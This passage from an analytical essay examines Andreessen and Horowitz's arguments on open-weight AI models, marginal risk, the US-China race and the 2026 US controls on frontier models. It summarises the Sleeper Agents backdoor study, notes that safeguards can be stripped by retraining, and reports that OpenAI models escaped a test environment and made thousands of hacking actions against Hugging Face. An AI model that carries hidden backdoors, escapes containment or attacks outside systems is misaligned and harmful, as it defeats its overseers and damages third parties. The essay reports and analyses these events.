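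This is largely right for ordinary software. People write source code as a list of instructions, so a programmer who finds a faulty line can rewrite it, and the update protects everyone who installs it. A model's weights are billions of numbers that training adjusted together, and no single number contains the model's knowledge of chemistry or its tendency to refuse certain requests. Researchers can trace some behaviour to patterns inside a model, but they can't read all of it and certify what it will do.

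In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Someone who downloaded such a model could inspect its weights without finding the hidden behaviour.

Another difference is that users of open-source software want its flaws fixed, whereas the main worry about a powerful AI model is that its user intends harm. Andreessen's own test is whether a system stays secure when anyone can get hold of it. The safeguards in open models fail that test, because people who download a model can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, and this costs far less than the original training. The developer cannot recall the copies. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), Nvidia's open letter of 24 July, which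 a16z signed, accepts that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control".

Andreessen and Horowitz reply in their letter that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Dario Amodei of Anthropic answered a few days later that openness might just as easily favour the attacker. In biology, he said, a capable model might help somebody weaponise a virus quickly while a defence takes years. The two sides are partly talking about different dangers. A company can fix a software flaw in days if a model finds it before attackers do, so the letter's argument holds for much of cybersecurity, but nobody can protect a population against a new virus that quickly.

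### Access for startups and universities

Andreessen said on the October 2023 episode that universities cannot afford to build modern AI because it needs so much capital. In its recommendations for the national AI action plan, a16z told the Trump administration that open models lower barriers to entry. In the firm's policy paper *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) expect startups and researchers to build mostly on open tools because they are cheap and easy to modify.

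The hosts' best argument is that researchers need open models. A scientist who wants to know how a model represents a lie has to look at its internal numbers, which a paid service does not show, and the company may retire the model halfway through the study. NTIA gave much the same reason for advising against a ban. But most of this research does not need the most capable model. NTIA also mentioned "structured access", which would let approved researchers study restricted weights under controlled conditions.

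A research permit would help professors more than startup founders. A startup that builds its product on a closed model would still depend on a supplier that may soon launch a rival product.

### Can the labs keep secrets anyway?

Andreessen also told Cowen that it was "very easy to steal software code from a company", for instance by hiring the cleaners to plug in a USB stick at three in the morning. According to the notes for *Ben Horowitz*, a November 2025 episode of *The a16z Show*, Horowitz thinks it was "always a delusion" to expect secrecy from Google and OpenAI, given how many of their staff are Chinese citizens.

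Theft does happen. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with taking confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. But an employee's nationality is a poor guide to whether they can copy a model's weights, which a company can keep from nearly all its staff. A thief will also usually want to keep a stolen model private, whereas publication makes it available to everyone. Secrecy may do little to keep a model from the Chinese military, which can employ spies, but it is much more effective against ordinary criminals.

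Distillation supports the hosts' argument better than the cleaners do, because a rival can learn from a closed model's answers without breaking in. Amodei himself thinks distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. Secrecy therefore mostly delays rivals, and its value depends on how far behind open models are.

Estimates of that gap have changed a lot. In April 2024, Withers wrote in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* that rising costs and secrecy might widen it, but it narrowed. Tunguz showed that after DeepSeek's R1 model came out in January 2025, open and closed models performed about equally for nearly a year on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers they prefer. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed by about three months on average. New closed models pulled ahead again in 2026.

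As of December 2026, the best open models are still some months behind the best closed ones. In July, the German broadcaster DW put China's lag behind the United States at just a few months. That figure compares countries, but it is a fair guide to the gap between open and closed models because Chinese companies have concentrated on open ones.

A short gap between closed and open models supports both sides of the argument. It means that open models compete with the leaders, but also that officials have only a few months between seeing a dangerous ability in a closed model and finding it in one that anybody can download.

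### Marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to that from tools people already have. A model that repeats what is in a library book, for example, adds little. Under their framework, an analyst names a specific threat, works out how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences cope, and then looks for evidence that open models make it worse. Finally, the analyst assesses how hard the new risk would be to defend against and states the assumptions behind the answer. The researchers found that the research of the time was too thin to measure marginal risk properly, and that studies often disagreed because they had examined different steps.

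Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) explains that NTIA used a version of this test, looking at the risks specific to open weights rather than those of AI in general. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA as calling the quantities "extremely difficult" to measure.

The evidence has improved since then. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company retrained one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the retrained model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model, though it might be slightly more capable in biology than other open models. In July 2026 the British and American government testing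 institutes found Kimi K3's hacking ability well below that of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

Both results favour the hosts, but the test can miss a large rise in total danger if it compares each release only with the one before, since each can add a little and still pass. Analysts should therefore also compare new models with what was available on a fixed date, say the start of 2024.

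### Reducing risk before release

Developers can also reduce some dangers before they publish a model by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about biological threats from the training data of fairly small models. The models still lacked this knowledge after the researchers retrained them on up to 300 million tokens of such text, and their other abilities did not suffer. However, they could still use the dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. Filtering would probably do less to prevent hacking, which relies on general programming skill. Still, it weakens the claim that governments must either ban open models or ignore them.

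### The push of July 2026

Kimi K3 revived a debate inside the Trump administration over restricting open-source models. In 2025, officials had considered several ways to discourage or block Chinese open models, but colleagues who feared harm to innovation had stopped every proposal. One source told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI labs or their allies brought the administration a new idea for banning open-source models. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".

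That is almost exactly the hosts' capture argument, and it would be damning if the anonymous source is right. The public record is more mixed. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed the July letter defending open weights, but only after people noticed that their names were missing. Anthropic did not sign, but Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and that stopping American businesses from using these models would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals.

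Amodei wants mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker ones. Masnick was unconvinced, and his headline accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. A testing rule would be harder on open developers because the owner of a closed model that fails testing can add filters and monitor customers, while an open developer has to change the model itself. This greater burden follows from a real difference in risk, but it would also suit Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model.

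In late July, OpenAI announced that two of its most advanced closed models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions over five days, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). OpenAI could change or withdraw its models afterwards, but the episode still supports the letter's point that keeping weights private does not make a model safe.

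### Whose interests does openness serve?

Critics could once attribute Andreessen's enthusiasm for open models to his seat on the board of Meta, which was the leading American publisher of open weights. Horowitz's name is on the statement of support that Meta (2023) collected for its open approach when it released Llama 2.

Meta has since moved away from open models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the first model in the line that replaced Llama as its flagship. It kept the weights private but said it hoped to open later versions. Andreessen Horowitz continued to defend open models. *Ben Horowitz*, a July 2026 episode (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), discusses the push to restrict them, and its notes describe Horowitz's view that they are critical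 for security, innovation and competition.

The charge that the hosts were serving Meta is therefore weaker than it was in 2023. It still has some force, because Meta also signed the July letter, and a company that keeps its best model private can still gain when free models take customers from OpenAI. But a16z has a more direct interest of its own, since it invests in startups that need cheap models to build on, although its OpenAI shares give it an opposing interest. Nvidia, which organised the letter, sells the chips that open models run on. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complained that self-interest on all sides had kept the debate shallow, which seems fair.

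The hosts' position has prevailed for now. In August 2026 the administration completed a voluntary framework under which companies can submit closed models for government review before release. The White House did not publish the framework, but according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), its text cannot be read as restricting open models once developers have released them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Sources told The Daily Signal that the framework could later expand to cover open models.

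## The race with China and the Trump administration's controls

Kimi K3 alarmed Washington because it was Chinese as well as open. Andreessen and Horowitz had been warning about Chinese AI for years by then. In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk in AI. On the July 2024 show, as quoted by Techdirt, Horowitz said Trump had told them both over dinner that AI was "very scary" but that "we absolutely have to win", because a Chinese victory would be very bad for the world. Horowitz preferred this to the Biden White House's "very complicated model of things".

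Andreessen set out his case at more length in February 2026, when Jeetu Patel, the president of Cisco, interviewed him for *The a16z Show*. StationLM's *Marc Andreessen* (2026) is a transcript. Taken together with the hosts' other remarks, it yields this argument:

1. Only the United States and China are serious contenders to build the most advanced AI.
2. Rules on AI development slow the country that adopts them.
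3. The winner will spread its values and power, because most of the world will run on its models.
4. The United States should therefore not restrict AI development.

The claim about contenders is close to true. Europe has Mistral, in Paris, but its models trail American and Chinese ones. According to mtslive, in *7/22*, Samsung planned to invest in Mistral in July 2026 partly to make Europe and Asia less dependent on American models, so some customers would like a third choice.

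### Do rules cost the United States its lead?

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, gave the best defence of the second claim in November 2025. He appeared with both hosts on an episode the firm lists as a16z's *David Sacks* (2025). In the transcript, StationLM's *Replay 2025* (2026), he says that some applications to export chips had waited two years for an answer, by which time the chips were obsolete. New models come out every three or four months, so he thought the United States would lose the race if each one needed approval.

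Andreessen said in February that a Chinese version of each American advance appears about two months later, either free or much cheaper. By that estimate, a compulsory 90-day review would last longer than the American lead.

A review before release mainly delays sales. While officials test the model, the developer can use it internally and start training the next one, and a rival cannot distil a model it has no access to. A month of review would probably cost an American company a month's revenue from the model but shorten its technical lead by much less than a month. A reporting requirement, like the one in the 2023 order, would have even less effect on either.

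China also regulates AI. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values", and those whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. In practice, a public chatbot needs official clearance, which is roughly the system Sacks warned against. Chinese labs have still stayed within months of American ones. The rules exempt research and products that companies do not offer to the public in China, which may explain why they have slowed Chinese labs so little.

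Beijing has also been tightening its control over Chinese AI companies' dealings abroad. Ethan Cook described new limits on foreign investment in advanced technology and an attempt to undo Meta's purchase of a Chinese AI firm in N2K CyberWire's *Changes to US AI policy landscape* (2026). On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that technology that is already public would be exempt and that open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing procedure. American startups that build on Chinese models could therefore have to wait for Beijing to license the next version.

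Andreessen also argued more broadly that rules slow progress. He said American productivity grew three times as fast between 1880 and 1930 as it has since 1971, and he mostly blamed regulation. But productivity growth also slowed in Western Europe and Japan in the 1970s, under quite different rules. His example of a harmful rule was that AI cannot get a doctor's licence, although a chatbot had helped him through food poisoning. That rule restricts how AI is used, which is the kind of regulation the hosts recommend elsewhere.

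### Whose values do the models spread?

Andreessen told Patel that Chinese developers test their models on Marxism and Xi Jinping Thought, that the models do very well, and that he wants his grandchildren "educated by the other kind of model". DeepSeek does report scores on C-Eval and CMMLU, two collections of Chinese exam questions that include Marxism among dozens of subjects. A high score shows that a model can answer the exam questions correctly, which an American model could also do without promoting Marxism.

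The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, provided better evidence for Andreessen's worry in September 2025, when it found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it compared them with. Users can change an open model, however, as the American company Perplexity did in early 2025 when it retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that Beijing censors. Andreessen's concern is still reasonable, because most users will not retrain a model and subtle bias is hard to find, but it applies most to models that a Chinese company runs on its own servers.

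Whether the leading country also gains power depends on how widely it uses AI. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that past industrial revolutions favoured the countries that spread a new technology through their whole economy, which were not always the ones that invented it. If he is right, a two-month lead in the laboratory matters less than the hosts suggest.

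### Why China leads in open models

Ramaswamy and Perault warn that 80 percent of developers building with open-source tools use Chinese ones, and that Chinese open models accounted for up to 30 percent of "all AI usage" in some weeks of 2025.

The 30 percent comes from *State of AI* (2025), a study by a16z and OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one account. The figure is a share of the tokens passing through OpenRouter, so it leaves out the ChatGPT app, access bought directly from the labs, and models that companies run on their own machines. OpenRouter's customers also like to shop around, which probably favours cheap models. The 30 percent was a peak, and the average over the year was about 13 percent.

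The 80 percent figure appears to come from an estimate by Martin Casado of a16z about startups that pitch to the firm, only a minority of which used open models at all. Ramaswamy and Perault also cite 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models, but automated systems download the same model repeatedly, so this is not a count of users. Chinese models do lead among open models, but they make up a much smaller share of all AI use than these numbers imply.

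Ramaswamy and Perault partly blame American policy, arguing that talk of licences and bans after ChatGPT's launch discouraged developers from releasing open models. The timing of Meta's decisions fits this argument badly. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, while California was debating SB 1047 and before NTIA had reported. It turned away from open flagship models only after NTIA had advised against restrictions and the Trump administration had endorsed open source.

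Company strategy explains more. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money by selling access to their models, so publishing their best weights would undercut their sales. Chinese labs have less to lose from publishing, because many foreign customers will not send data to servers in China and the labs struggle to get enough advanced chips to serve the whole world. Andreessen also focused on companies in his February account. He said DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, had surprised China's establishment as much as America's, and that its success started a contest among Chinese firms to lead in open source.

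### Released weights reach China too

A country that wants to protect its lead in AI has a reason not to publish its best models. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a Llama model into a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. Meta replied that its terms forbade military use and that one outdated model was irrelevant to a country investing so much in AI. The case shows that the Chinese military will use American weights, but the model had only 13 billion parameters, so it does not show that the military gained much from them.

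The hosts reply that secrets leak anyway, and the White House has since given an example. According to mtslive, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said in July 2026 that Moonshot had developed Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5, a closed Anthropic model. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions that could have cut Americans off from Chinese open models, and nearly 200 companies asked the government not to restrict their access.

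This reply defends open models but weakens the race argument. If China can copy any American advance within a couple of months, the lead will be brief whatever Washington does, so there is less reason to give up safety rules to protect it. But if secrecy can preserve the lead, publishing weights gives some of it away.

The hosts could answer that the race is for users. Free American models would then help the United States by displacing free Chinese ones, which is roughly what Ramaswamy and Perault want. Andreessen also allowed that open source might win and neither country would own the platform, as happened when Linux destroyed the market for proprietary Unix systems. A race for users is the most coherent version of their view, but if it lasts many years, there is little reason to fear a month of safety testing.

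### Researchers who reject the race framing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, disputes the idea of a race. He and Stephen Cave warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, by encouraging governments to cut corners on safety and making cooperation harder. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese national effort to reach superhuman AI first, and that Americans might provoke one by assuming it already existed.

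*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the danger mathematically. Each team has an ability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Teams that would be content with a rival's safe victory have no reason to skimp on safety, but teams skimp more the more they dread losing. In this model, persuading Americans that a Chinese victory would be terrible makes a disaster more likely, whoever wins.

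Andreessen can fairly point out that Chinese national plans have treated AI as a central technology for years, and DeepSeek's founder has said his goal is human-level AI. China is plainly competing, but most of its official plans concern using AI in industry and government, and there is less evidence of an all-out effort to build superintelligence.

The US government has not treated the race as all-important either. Chips are probably China's biggest constraint, yet Trump has allowed Nvidia to sell China some powerful ones, as N2K CyberWire noted. When chips came up in February, Andreessen gave the arguments for and against export controls and said his firm was not very active on the subject.

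### From the endorsement to the June 2026 order

On the July 2024 show, Andreessen read out the Republican platform's promise to "repeal the dangerous executive order" on AI and said he and Horowitz had confirmed it with Trump. Horowitz replied that it sounded like a good plan. Trump repealed the order, and his AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for faster innovation, more data centres and more exports of American AI. It also encouraged open models and told CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

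The hosts' influence grew. By February 2026, White House officials and Republican congressional aides considering AI policy regularly called a16z before anyone else outside government, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026). Andreessen also joined the president's council of science and technology advisers, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026).

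Then Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected partners. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that the White House stopped Anthropic from adding more partners. Officials drafted an order under which companies could voluntarily submit models for testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Trump postponed the signing on 21 May, saying the order might hinder America's lead over China. Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had called him. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary vetting would turn into licensing, or that a later president would make it compulsory.

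Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* that Trump signed a weaker version in early June, which asks companies for up to 30 days' access. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

### The controls of summer 2026

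Within two weeks the government had forced two models off the market by other means. On 12 June it used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Coinlive, the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. A Reuters report reproduced in West Coast Stat Views' *Another one of those stories that we really need Patrick Boyle for* (2026) says officials had not told the company exactly what worried them. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, but Fortune (2026) judged that the United States still had "essentially a licensing regime".

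OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that, according to CNBC's sources in July, officials were now deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. Dean Ball, who had helped write the Action Plan, argued in a passage quoted by Techdirt that the government was in fact approving them without knowing what would satisfy it. Nobody had written down requirements for companies to consult.

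By the hosts' reasoning, these controls were a bad way to compete with China. Sacks had complained on their show that Biden's limits on chip exports pushed other countries towards Huawei. Cutting foreigners off from Fable 5 gave them a similar reason to choose a Chinese model, which the US government couldn't switch off.

### Is this the cartel the hosts predicted?

Andreessen had predicted a protected cartel of two or three big AI companies under Biden, but the controls of 2026 hurt the biggest companies first. Anthropic had supported voluntary vetting and then lost its two best products for 19 days, whereas the "bootleggers" in Andreessen's argument profit from the regulation they support. No startup needed permission to train a model, and the framework that followed in August did not restrict released open models.

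The controls resembled the licensing Andreessen feared, and they went much further than the 2023 order's reporting requirement. They were also less predictable than Altman's proposed licence, which would have come with safety standards. The controls hurt small companies mainly as customers. When OpenAI could offer GPT-5.6 to only a few American companies, a startup without access might have had to compete with a larger firm that had it.

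The White House accord of 29 September 2026 comes closer to an arrangement between government and large companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The accord is voluntary and doesn't apply to startups, so it does not shut them out. That could change if Congress or large customers required every company to have the same kind of audit, which startups may not be able to afford as easily as these six, who are among the world's richest technology companies.

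Founders do not seem worried so far. At San Francisco's Tech Week in October, investors and AI founders were delighted with the White House's hands-off approach, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026).

### The charge of inconsistency

On 29 June 2026, while Fable 5 was still offline, Techdirt accused the hosts of abandoning their principles. It argued that Trump had done what they had accused Biden of planning, and "it's crickets from Marc and Ben". It said they had always cared more about access than policy. On the July 2024 show, they had complained that Biden would not meet them and talked warmly of dinner with Trump. The investor Jason Calacanis had likewise said that Silicon Valley's leaders turned against Biden because he "didn't return their calls".

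Calacanis does not speak for Andreessen or Horowitz, and they had given policy reasons for their endorsement, including cryptocurrency. In their defence on AI, Horowitz said on the same show that the government should regulate once "things start happening that do need regulation", and a model that can find security holes in critical software may well qualify. But their rule is to regulate harmful uses, and the June order cut people off by nationality, whatever they were using the models for, so by that standard the hosts should have objected.

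Others who favour light regulation did. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute said the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic", according to the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight* (2026). PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the industry even missed Biden's approach.

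The hosts made a few public comments. According to Coinlive, Andreessen posted a long satire on X at the time of the Anthropic order that mocked the arguments for and against AI regulation and reached no conclusion. On 25 June he spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The notes to *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026) list export controls among the subjects and give his view that regulation is one of the biggest barriers to progress. Horowitz defended open models in late July, which put him at odds with some administration officials.

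Neither man appears to have publicly criticised the withdrawal of Anthropic's models or the limits on GPT-5.6. They may have objected in private, where a presidential adviser and a firm that the White House calls first can expect to be heard. A16z also has a financial interest in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. On 16 July the firm repeated the Sacks episode, which warned that government approval of new models would lose the race to China. *Replay 2025* (Horowitz, Andreessen and colleagues, 2026) presented the episode as part of a summer series of repeats.
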